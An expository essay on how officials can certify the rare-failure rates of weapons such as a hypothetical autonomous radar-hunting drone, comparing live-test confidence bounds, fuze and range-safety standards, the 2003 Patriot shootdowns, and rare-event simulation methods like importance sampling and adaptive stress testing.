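Some tests cannot be run live because testers have too few copies of an enemy system. Engineers with a validated model of one enemy radar can put 50 in a simulated valley at almost no extra cost, whereas 50 physical emulators would be expensive to build and slow to move. The F-35 shows that this can work. But engineers must correctly model both the single radar and how 50 of them share information, and the way they share information may be harder to learn.

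Some weapons can't be fully tested live because there is **too little space**. According to DOT&E, modern weapons on both sides need more airspace than American ranges have. A simulated range can be any size, and the physics of a missile's flight is much the same in the second thousand kilometres as in the first. Simulation is therefore reliable here as long as the weapon doesn't meet anything new on the way.

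Secrecy is an even better reason to use simulation. If the Air Force has a jamming technique that it can't risk transmitting in the open, its own engineers still know exactly how the technique works. They can model it in a secure facility, or test it against real hardware in a shielded room, without revealing it to anyone else.

Simulation cannot make up for **ignorance** of how an enemy weapon behaves. If analysts don't know how a new missile responds to jamming, engineers cannot build that response into a physical target or a program. Simulation may even make matters worse. A missing target leaves an obvious gap in the test plan, but a programmer has to enter some value for the missile's response, even if it is a guess, and the results then look exactly like results against a known missile.

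Some evidence suggests that ignorance of enemy weapons is part of the problem. DOT&E says that recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated for use in operational tests. Success against those two is weak evidence that a system would work against a missile unlike either. In missile defence, DOT&E has reported since fiscal 2021 that enemy threats are developing faster than either flight-test targets or detailed threat models. The models should have kept up if physical targets were the only thing in short supply.

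That is not conclusive, because validating a model also takes people and money. DOT&E notes that missile-defence testers lack an accredited model even of Patriot, an American system that the Army has operated for decades, so enemy secrecy cannot explain that gap. Even the Joint Simulation Environment still needs more aircraft, emitters and weapons before it can represent the first night of a war against a major power. Some models are therefore missing because too little work has gone into them, and a programme that wants more simulated threats could pay for them.

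A live test can show how a drone performs against an enemy system that no one understands well enough to simulate. If an army captures an enemy radar, for example, testers can fly the drone at it without knowing how the radar works. Combat provides the same kind of evidence on a larger scale, as when American ships and ground batteries faced Iranian missiles in 2025.

Analysts may also know an enemy missile well except for one feature. DOT&E recommends what it calls parametric targets, which let engineers vary the uncertain features and see how much the result changes.

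Suppose analysts expect an enemy missile to change its radar frequency when a ship jams it, but don't know whether the change takes two seconds or a fifth of a second. (The numbers are invented.) In simulation, the ship's jammer defeats 90 per cent of the slow missiles and 40 per cent of the fast ones. If the analysts think there is a 70 per cent chance that the missile is slow, the average is 75 per cent. But that figure would be wrong for either missile, so an official should put both rates on the certificate and state that nobody knows which applies.

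If the results had been 90 and 85 per cent, the unknown delay would hardly matter. The official could accept a claim of at least 85 per cent without knowing how the missile worked, provided the rest of the model was sound. Simulation can be credible evidence despite some ignorance when the result stays acceptable across everything the enemy might plausibly have done.

That depends on the real missile's behavior being within the range the engineers tried. If the missile ignores the jamming and steers by the heat of the ship's funnel instead, the engineers will not find the problem whatever delay they choose.

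Learned software makes such a range much harder to define. The missile's uncertainty was in a single number with sensible limits, but the radar-hunting drone's designers do not know what a real radar and its decoys will look like after the enemy has hung netting over the radar and welded false antennas onto the decoys. Engineers can vary the colour of the netting and the shape of the antennas, but an enemy who recovers a crashed drone can test disguises on the actual software and choose one that works. An official could reasonably certify the drone against the radars and decoys that analysts have examined, with a date beside each, and require new tests when the enemy changes them.

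## What a limited number of live runs can show about rare failures

Even with a generous budget, a safe range and real enemy radars to attack, the testers of the radar-hunting drone would struggle to show that it almost never attacks the wrong thing. A drone that makes a wrong attack once in 1,000 flights will usually complete 40 flights without one, so the official needs to know how many such flights would be enough.

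### Counting clean runs

Let p be the chance that the drone attacks the wrong thing on any one flight. Its chance of a clean flight is 1 − p, and if the flights are independent, its chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. The testers want the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-20 stroke of luck, so they solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This is the highest failure rate still compatible with the record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so p is roughly 3/n.

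For the drone's 40 clean flights, the exact bound is 7.2 per cent. The official can rule out a drone that attacks the wrong thing more often than about once in 14 flights, and not much else. (This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the drone is better than that. Such a chance would also depend on what the official believed before the tests.)

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
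|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Allowing for one failure raises the number of runs needed by about 58 per cent, from 299 to 473. A team that planned 299 flights and saw one wrong attack can't just fly another 174 and claim the 1 per cent bound, because that gives the drone two chances to pass. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass this two-stage test about 7.6 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent, so the team has to choose its stopping rule before the first flight.

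The test can also fail good weapons. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure, a drone needs a true failure rate of about one in 2,800, some 28 times lower than the 1 per cent that the test demonstrates. A drone that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail the test.

### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers have worried about this problem for decades. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley centre argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can measure the failure rates such software must achieve.

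Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before it failed. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for that failure with one copy, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Waiting for one failure is the shortest version of the test, and it gives a very imprecise estimate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the required rate, testers would need to run it three times as long without a failure.

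They then consider whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the fall in the failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

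Debugging improves reliability more slowly over time because the bugs that cause failures most often are found first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system for which running tests almost 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. It also cites data from some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

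Butler and Finelli find that testing can be practical for a system that receives only one input a day. If testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 16 months. They think few real-time systems can be tested this quickly, because a system with few inputs usually does more work on each, and the testers must also check every answer. A weapon somewhat resembles a system with few inputs, since its requirement often applies to each flight or each target. But a live drone flight can't be completed in a tenth of a second, so testing at that speed means replacing live runs with simulation.

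### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask how likely a system is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises that belief as evidence arrives.

Suppose the observer has no prior opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

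t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a one-in-11 chance of another 10,000. An official who wants to be 99 per cent sure of another 1,000 failure-free hours needs to see 99,000 first.

Similarly, the drone's 40 clean flights give even odds that the next 40 will be clean too. If the army plans 1,000 sorties in the first month, the chance of completing them all without a wrong attack is under 4 per cent by this reckoning. The estimate assumes complete ignorance beforehand, so it is surely too pessimistic for a drone built by competent engineers. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people may disagree over how to represent ignorance, but say that such disagreements cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

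An observer who starts out more confident in a system can reach a much more favourable conclusion about its reliability, but that conclusion then depends mostly on the starting belief. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without a failure, but is prepared to test it for only 1,000 hours. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

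An advocate of simulation could suggest that the official base a starting estimate on the five million simulated drone flights. Suppose the official counts them as real flights, with their 12 wrong attacks, and then adds the 40 live flights, which had none. The estimated rate falls from 2.40000 wrong attacks per million flights to 2.39998. The calculation is valid, but the live flights have almost no effect on the estimate, so the official is still relying on the simulator.

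A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next product will succeed. For an observer with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes out of n. After ten successful weapons in a row, there would still be a one-in-12 chance that the next one falls short. The formula also depends on the new product being like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

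### Where testing can reach the number

The limit is less severe for small programs. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, replies in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that testers can measure reliability in at least some useful cases. He uses 99 per cent confidence, which changes the 3 in the shortcut to 4.6, so supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes 4.61 million successful tests.

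Millions of tests can be easy to run. Ashmore's team ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core for a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, a 32-core machine would complete 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes. Within a day, it could test all of the about 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, so there would be no need to estimate anything from a sample.

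Ashmore also explains why a rough estimate of how often software fails is useful. Suppose a machine fails if a single part breaks, which happens once in 100,000 uses, or if its software and a mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails once in 100 uses. Engineers who assume that the software is practically perfect will spend their effort on the single part. But if the software also fails once in 100 uses, and the two fail independently, they will fail together once in 10,000 uses. That is ten times as often as the single part breaks, so the engineers should have been working on the software and its backup.

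His method could help with some of the drone's software. The routine that checks whether the drone is inside its permitted area takes only a few numbers as input, and testers could run it millions of times on a bench. They can't do the same for the camera software. A grey image of just ten by ten pixels has about 10^240 possible versions, so testers have to sample, and they need to know which images the camera will capture in service.

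Ashmore acknowledges that the test inputs have to follow the same distribution as those in operation, and that the team needs an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For real-time software, which has to be tested by the hour, he calculates 4.61 million hours of testing, which he says strains plausibility. His reply therefore applies to a different kind of software from Butler and Finelli's, whose paper he cites when he explains the limit.

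Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that about 46,000 failure-free demands would support a failure rate of one in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence. He reports that testers ran a test of this kind on the protection software of England's Sizewell B nuclear power station after it had received its licence. The evidence for the licence included intensive tests, but they were not statistically representative of real demands. Experts agreed that this evidence supported a rate of only one failure in 1,000 demands, short of the original target of one in 10,000. A review of the plant's wider safety case then showed that one in 1,000 was good enough.

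### How strict military requirements are

Many military requirements are far less strict than one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the enemy may require complicated technology, while protection against accidents may require simple designs.

Live tests are usually enough to establish a hit rate. To show that the drone hits at least 90 per cent of radars, its testers could plan 29 flights and allow no misses, or 76 and allow three. The 37 hits in 40 flights are not enough to show this, but the testers could fly enough live tests to do so without a simulator.

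Safety requirements for explosives are much stricter. A fuze must keep a warhead from exploding until it is safely clear of the people who fired it. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), an engineer's briefing for the US Army, lists the limits in MIL-STD-1316, the military standard for fuzes. No more than one fuze in a million may arm before launch, one in 10,000 before it leaves the tube, and one in 1,000 before it is a safe distance away.

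In range safety, a flight termination system stops or destroys a rocket that strays off course. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires such a system to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. This matches the 2,995-run row of the table, but the regulation requires an analysis rather than 2,995 launches. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) also covers system reliability in a chapter on analysis, though its chapter on testing and analysing components such as batteries and receivers is much longer.

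The Pentagon's general standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, sorts hazards by severity and probability. Engineers usually take its "improbable" level to mean less than one in a million. Under the standard, they should preferably use representative data on how often a hazard occurs, but they may describe the probability in words when those data are missing.

| Requirement | Highest rate allowed | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | How developers show compliance |
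|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket's flight termination system works | 1 failure in 1,000 | 2,995 | Reliability analysis |
| Fuze does not arm before a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Calculation, supported by tests |
| Fuze does not arm before leaving the tube | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | Calculation, supported by tests |
| Fuze does not arm before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | Calculation, supported by tests |
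| Airliner's flight control does not fail catastrophically | 1 in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours | Standards for developing the software |

An earlier edition of the fuze standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, requires developers to calculate the failure rate and to verify it by test and analysis only "to the extent practical". Developers usually begin with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of faults would lead to an accident. If a warhead can arm early only when two locks both fail, and each lock fails independently once in 1,000 times, the warhead will arm early once in a million times. About 3,000 trials of each lock without a failure can then support a figure that would otherwise take three million such trials of the whole fuze.

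The independence has to come from the design. According to Redington, fuzes since the Second World War have needed two independent signals from their surroundings before they arm. A shell's fuze, for example, might arm only after both the jolt of firing and the spin that follows. Review boards then examine the design and insist on knowing exactly how it works.

Army guidance puts the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic at around 100 per cent. Engineers may leave the software out of the calculation if a simple lock with a low failure rate stands between it and the explosive. The one-in-a-million figure therefore depends only on parts that people understand and can test.

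Redington says that the result depends on the quality of the assumptions, and he does not treat it as proof of safety. He also says that systems fail in new ways despite rigorous analysis. He traces the early end of a space shuttle mission in 1997 to a technician who ignored an instruction to cut some strings with scissors.

None of these fuze limits covers an attack on the wrong target. The standard's failure rate applies only until the weapon reaches a safe distance or friendly forces no longer need protection. A drone that flew for an hour, armed as designed and then attacked a bus would have met every fuze requirement in the table. The official has to set a separate limit for wrong attacks, and a limit as strict as the one on early arming would be too strict to prove with live runs.

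### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

Even a low failure rate can kill people, as it did with the Patriot air-defence system in 2003. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents in March and April, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The U.S. Army confirmed that three people died.

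The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board estimated that they could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. With that many observations, even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen sometimes.

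Two losses in 41,000 flights is a rate of one in 20,500. Two events give only a loose estimate, and the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. If each of the 60 units had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, with an error rate of less than one in a million per observation.

No realistic live trial would have measured that. If the Army had flown 1,000 friendly sorties past its batteries before the war, under identical conditions, it would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing even one shootdown at the rate seen in Iraq. By contrast, nine successes out of nine are enough to support a success rate of at least 72 per cent against that sort of missile.

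Percentages can make such a record sound better than it is. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an officer who had led a Patriot task force in Israel defended the system by saying that 99.8 per cent of sorties had not been engaged by their own side. At that rate, Patriot would have engaged about 32 friendly aircraft in the 15,800 sorties flown by then. There had been two losses, so the actual figure was higher, at about 99.99 per cent.

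The case is weaker evidence for the limits of live testing than it appears from these numbers. The board found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. Live trials could not have measured the rate of shootdowns, but they had already exposed one of the faults that caused them.

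Patriot's software was not learned autonomy, and people were operating it. But the board says that the system ran largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust it, an approach that suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving the operators more control, which would reduce the danger even if no one measured the old error rate more precisely.

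### When runs are not independent or representative

The formula is valid only if the runs are independent trials, which they rarely are on a test range. Suppose the interceptor's 60 flights are spread evenly over six days, and whether it attacks the wrong thing depends entirely on the light that day. The team has then tested six kinds of light, ten times each. Sixty independent clean runs would give an upper bound of 4.9 per cent on the failure rate, but six would give 39 per cent. Real flights usually fall between these extremes, and the team cannot tell where unless it knows what causes the failures.

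The live runs also have to match the conditions the drone will meet in service. A drone might never make a wrong attack over sand but make one on every tenth flight over snow. If a fifth of its flights in service are over snow, its true failure rate is 2 per cent. Three hundred clean desert flights would give an upper bound of 1 per cent, which is below the true rate, and 300,000 would lower the bound further without ever testing the drone over snow.

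Littlewood says that nobody can test a program in one environment and use reliability models to predict how it will do in another. Testers can partly guard against this problem by flying mostly in hard conditions. If the drone doesn't fail there, its failure rate is probably even lower in ordinary conditions. But this works only if testers know which conditions are hard, and learned software might find a plain grey road harder than a snowstorm.

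### What retraining does to the record

Developers who find a fault in learned software will probably retrain it, and the official must then decide how much the earlier flights still count as evidence. For ordinary programs, Littlewood's conservative answer is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free runs since the last repair, because a repair may introduce a new fault that makes the software worse by any amount.

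He was writing about hand-written code, which a programmer can sometimes change in one place without affecting the rest. Retraining can change how a neural network responds to almost any image, so the case for restarting the count is, if anything, stronger. If the drone flies 2,000 sorties without a failure, is retrained, and then flies another 995 without a failure, the conservative count is 995. That puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent that 2,995 flights would have given.

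The old flights still count as evidence for the airframe, radio and flight controls, which have not changed. The team can also replay the old camera recordings through the new software to look for mistakes. This is a sensible check, but the recordings show only what the old software pointed the camera at. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the team has no recording of what the camera would have seen.

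Restarting the count also helps the developer, because it erases earlier failures from the record. Suppose a drone has a true failure rate of 1 per cent, and each retraining changes which mistakes it makes but not how often it fails. It has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 299 clean flights. If the developer retrains it after every failed attempt, it has a better-than-even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. An official who agrees to restart the count should ask how many times the developer has already restarted it.

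### The exposure that comes after fielding

A successful weapon will soon fly far more often in service than it did in testing. If an army launches 500 drones a day, within six days it will exceed the 2,995 flights needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. After 200 days it will have made 100,000 flights. Even if the drones exactly meet their limit of one wrong attack per 100,000 flights, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one wrong attack will have happened by then.

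Very low limits on failure rates can be reasonable even when nobody can test whether a system meets them, because small risks add up over many flights. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of 1,000 airliners flying for 30 years. A system that fails once in a billion hours would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing somewhere in that fleet.

Service can also supply the missing evidence, but only after deployment. Littlewood stresses that his limits apply to what people can establish beforehand, and that some systems have later shown very high reliability in use. An army could introduce the drone slowly, say over empty desert first, and allow more flights as the failure-free record grows. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, each increase should be small compared with the number of flights already completed, or the army will have too little evidence to support the additional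 flights.

That policy depends on the army noticing every failure. An airliner with a software fault usually lands, and engineers can read its recorders. A drone that dives on the wrong lorry destroys its camera, and friendly soldiers may not reach the site for months. Unless the drone transmits its footage before impact, the army may record the attack as a success.

### What the limit leaves open

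An advocate of simulation can show that 40 live flights are too few to certify a rate of 2.4 wrong attacks per million, because the live bound of 7.2 per cent is about 30,000 times higher. That does not prove that simulation should supply the number, and engineers who accept this limit on live testing have responded to it in quite different ways.

Civil aviation relies on guidelines for how developers write software. In *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, Rushby (2013) thinks that testing can feasibly demonstrate a failure rate of about one in 1,000 and not much better. He explains that developers of the most critical aircraft software must meet 66 objectives, such as tracing every requirement through to the code. Manufacturers also test the whole system extensively, but this testing doesn't count towards certification. Software limited to one failure in ten million hours must meet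 65 objectives, while software limited to one in a billion must meet 66. Rushby finds this puzzling because nobody has shown how the extra work makes failures a hundred times rarer.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest another approach for a complex system with a simple backup. The complex part will certainly have some faults, but the backup may be so simple that it has none. If the complex part fails once in 10,000 times and there is a one-in-100 chance that the backup is imperfect, the two together fail at most about once in a million times. Testers can support the one-in-10,000 figure with about 30,000 runs without a failure, while engineers justify the one-in-100 figure by proof and inspection.

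A backup that simple could enforce the boundary of the drone's mapped area but could not choose between targets inside it. Rushby also warns that backups can fail in practice. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines for lack of fuel because the fuel computer in control could not send out its data and the backups did not take over.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, want mathematical proof that a robot or vehicle's overall failure rate is below a stated limit. They reject ordinary simulated testing as a substitute, arguing that differences between simulation and reality can make the risk look smaller than it is. Their proposal is still a research programme, so officials cannot yet use it to certify a drone.

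The official can also refuse or narrow the certificate, and the shortage of live runs is as good a reason to do that as to rely on simulation. Checking the simulated rate of 2.4 wrong attacks per million by live flights alone would take about 1.25 million flights without a wrong attack, and testers who could fly that many would not need the simulated figure.

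## Whether simulation can measure the rare failures that live runs cannot

With a fast simulator, a team can simulate more flights of the radar-hunting drone in one night than an army could fly in years. It can also use rare-event simulation, which steers simulated runs towards failures and then corrects the estimated failure rate for that steering. A few thousand such runs can sometimes give as precise an estimate as millions of ordinary ones. But the estimate is of the simulated drone's failure rate, and the official needs to know the real drone's.

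### Importance sampling

Most simulated flights teach the team very little. If nearly all the drone's wrong attacks happen when it meets a lorry with a tall roof rack in low sun, a flight over an empty road at noon is almost wasted. In importance sampling, the team simulates the dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the difference.

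Let p(x) be the chance of meeting conditions x in service, and q(x) the chance of meeting them in the steered simulation. Each run gets a weight,

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

and the estimated failure rate over N runs is

(1/N) × (the sum of the weights of the runs that failed).

Suppose one flight in 1,000 meets such a lorry in low sun, and the team sets the simulator so that half the flights do. Each of those flights has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and every other flight has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. In 10,000 simulated flights the drone makes 12 wrong attacks, all on lorries in low sun. The estimate is 12 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 2.4 per million. The unsteered simulation gave the same estimate, also from 12 failures, but needed five million flights, 500 times as many.

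*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weighted estimate is right on average. The simulator draws conditions x with chance q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the weight and leaves p(x). The proof requires the team to know p(x). If the drone will really meet those lorries on one flight in 100, the estimate should be 24 per million, and nothing in the 10,000 runs would show that the team had p(x) wrong.

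The team can also steer the simulated flights towards the wrong conditions. None of the roughly 5,000 ordinary flights failed, but a single failure, with its weight of about 2, would have raised the estimate from 2.4 to 202 per million. The low estimate is therefore right only if ordinary flights almost never fail, and 5,000 ordinary flights without a failure do not rule out a failure rate for such flights as high as 600 per million.

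Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper confidence bound that allows for this. They draw a share α of the runs from the steered conditions and the rest from service conditions, so that no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the simulated system's failure rate is then at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. They tried it on a simulated cruise control that has to brake behind another car. They had worked out which starting conditions were safe by assuming hard braking, and then tested those conditions on a car that braked much more gently. Their bound approached the true failure rate roughly in proportion to the number of runs, while the ordinary bound improved only with the square root.

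That advantage does not carry over to the drone. With half the runs steered, W is 2, and at 95 per cent confidence the first two terms add up to about 4 per million. The last term is about 1,700 per million however well the team steers, so the bound is about 700 times the estimate. Reducing that term to 2.4 per million would take about seven million runs. Without any steering, 10,000 flights with no failures would give a tighter bound of 300 per million.

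This disappointing result arises because a guarantee that assumes nothing about ordinary flights must allow for rare failures among them, and the team can rule those out only by simulating a great many ordinary flights. Importance sampling can produce a precise estimate from relatively few simulations, but only if the team knows where the failures are.

### Subset simulation

When the team doesn't know which conditions are dangerous, subset simulation can look for them in stages. It expresses a rare probability as a product of commoner ones:

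P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ).

Here F is the failure, and F₁ to Fₘ are a series of increasingly near misses, each of which includes the next.

Suppose the drone's software scores every object from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to a radar, and the drone attacks anything above 0.95. The team simulates 1,000 flights and records the highest score in each for anything other than a radar. In 100 of the flights, that score is at least 0.30. The team makes small random changes to the light, traffic and route of those 100, rejecting any change that takes the score below 0.30, until it has 1,000 flights that score at least that much. It also accepts common conditions more often than rare ones, to keep them in the same proportions as in service. The top 100 of these flights score at least 0.50, and the team repeats the process from them with 0.50 as the new minimum.

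After five such stages, 24 per cent of the flights in the latest group end in a wrong attack. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.24, which is again 2.4 per million, and the team has needed only about 5,500 simulated flights. The sampling error is larger than it would be if the flights were independent, because each new flight resembles the one it came from.

The method works best when near misses lead gradually to failures. A missile's miss distance, for example, usually changes smoothly as the wind increases, so the team can use near misses to find failures. But a single reflection may make a trained classifier's score jump from 0.1 to 0.99, with no near misses in between. Scores of 0.30 and 0.50 may then lead the team to other cases, so that it overlooks this failure and its estimate is too low.

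### Searching for failures with a learning opponent

In adaptive stress testing, a program learns to make a simulated system fail. At each step it introduces a small disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading. It scores higher for likelier disturbances and is penalized if the run ends without a failure, with a larger penalty the further the system was from failing. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

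Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the search program adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Purely random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs.

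These numbers make the search look slightly more efficient than it was. The program had already practised on 1,000 runs, and the researchers had used more runs to tune it. Still, it found failures where random simulation found none, and it did so in commercial software. (A simple textbook driving model crashed in 40.1 per cent of the random runs.)

The 94.6 per cent measures how well the search program finds failures, not how dangerous the truck is. Under random errors, the 2,000 runs without a failure put the truck's failure rate below 0.15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but that figure depends on which errors the researchers chose. Warner and colleagues set a limit on sensor error without measuring the truck's sensors, and argued that a truck whose sensors meet the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

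That argument depends on whether the errors persist over time, as well as on their size. In the simulation, each moment's error is independent of the last, but a real sensor that misplaces a car in one frame will often misplace it in the same direction in the next. A steady error that is almost impossible in the simulation might therefore be fairly common on the road.

The search program also tended to find one kind of crash and repeat it. Warner and colleagues compared it with diffusion-based failure sampling, which generates sensor errors using the type of model that turns random noise into pictures. The team simulates a batch of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the truck closest to a collision, retrains the model on them, and repeats with a new batch.

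This method caused a collision in only nine of 300 runs, about 3 per cent, but the crashes were more varied and needed errors that were much less unlikely. Five of the collisions were the fault of the planning software. In the other four, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the crash. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, use the term "false rejection" for failing a vehicle over a situation it could never have handled.

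Warner and colleagues also grouped the crashes from stress testing into three typical patterns of sensor error. They report that adding these patterns back into the same scenario, or a similar one, reproduces the crashes. Errors along the road mattered more than errors across it. Engineers can use these findings, although they don't include a failure rate.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained diffusion models on a simulated crossroads with two cars. To find the true distribution of crashes in their simulator, they first ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. When the other car came from the south, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 crashes, or 1.45 per million, compared with 757 per million when it came from the north.

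Because the failure rate differs by road, a single overall rate is accurate only if it is calculated from the right mix of conditions. If the other car is equally likely to come from any of the four roads, the overall rate is about 218 per million. If it comes from the south 97 per cent of the time and from each of the other roads 1 per cent of the time, the rate falls to about 10 per million, even though neither car drives differently.

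| Method | How the team steers the runs | What the team gets |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | No steering | A failure rate, if enough failures occur |
| Importance sampling | Makes chosen conditions more common | A failure rate, after weighting |
| Subset simulation | Moves in stages from near misses to failures | A failure rate, as a product of stages |
| Adaptive stress testing | Trains a program to cause likely failures | Examples of failures, often of one kind |
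| Diffusion-based failure sampling | Trains a model to generate errors that cause failures | Varied examples of failures |

A team can sometimes use a search for failures to estimate how often they occur. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* that steering a diffusion model with a score for closeness to failure is a form of importance sampling, so in principle the team could weight the failures it found to estimate their rate. It would still need to know how often each set of conditions occurs in service, and Khandait and colleagues use their method to find failures, not to certify a rate.

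### Sampling error and the reality gap

Suppose a team simulates ten million flights and sees 20 failures, or two per million. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the simulated failure rate is 1.2 to 3.1 per million. With a billion flights and 2,000 failures, the interval narrows to between 1.9 and 2.1 per million.

The team also extends the real drone's live record from 40 flights to 300, still without a wrong attack. The upper confidence bound on the real failure rate is then 1 per cent, or 10,000 per million. That bound is 5,000 times the simulated rate, and the other 990 million simulated flights don't change it.

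The live record is consistent with the simulated rate, but also with much worse rates. A drone that failed 5,000 times per million flights, 2,500 times the simulated rate, would still have a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. A failure-free record of 300 flights is therefore only about 4.5 times as likely at the simulated rate as at this much higher one.

The notation of He and colleagues shows where the remaining error comes from. They write the real risk as

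E[f(x)], with x drawn from P(x; φ, π),

where f(x) is 1 if scenario x ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't, φ describes how the real system behaves, and π describes its real surroundings. A simulator draws its scenarios from estimates of φ and π. As the team adds runs, its average settles on the failure rate of the estimated system in the estimated surroundings. If the estimates are wrong, it settles on the wrong number.

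The crossroads study shows that an estimate can have little sampling error and still not predict how often real cars crash. Its estimate of 1.45 per million is based on 1,028 simulated crashes, so sampling error is only about 6 per cent of the rate. But Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise at a level that would produce a reasonable number of failures, so no one should expect a real car to crash at that rate.

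Some methods try to correct a simulator with live data. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) mentions one called Sim2Val, which uses paired real and simulated measurements and a statistical technique called control variates. In its simplest form, a team simulates each live flight, then adds the average difference between the live and simulated results to the failure rate from a larger set of simulated flights.

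The correction can work well for hit rates. If the drone hits its target in 90 per cent of 300 live flights and in 92 per cent of the simulated copies of those flights, the team subtracts the two-point difference from a simulated hit rate of 93 per cent to get 91. Wrong attacks, however, will almost certainly not occur in either the 300 live flights or their simulated copies. The average difference is then zero, so the corrected figure is still two per million, and the team has learned almost nothing about whether it is right.

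### Splitting a rare failure into two commoner events

Advocates of simulation can reply that testers don't have to measure a rare failure directly. Many failures are rare because they happen only in rare situations, which testers can create on purpose.

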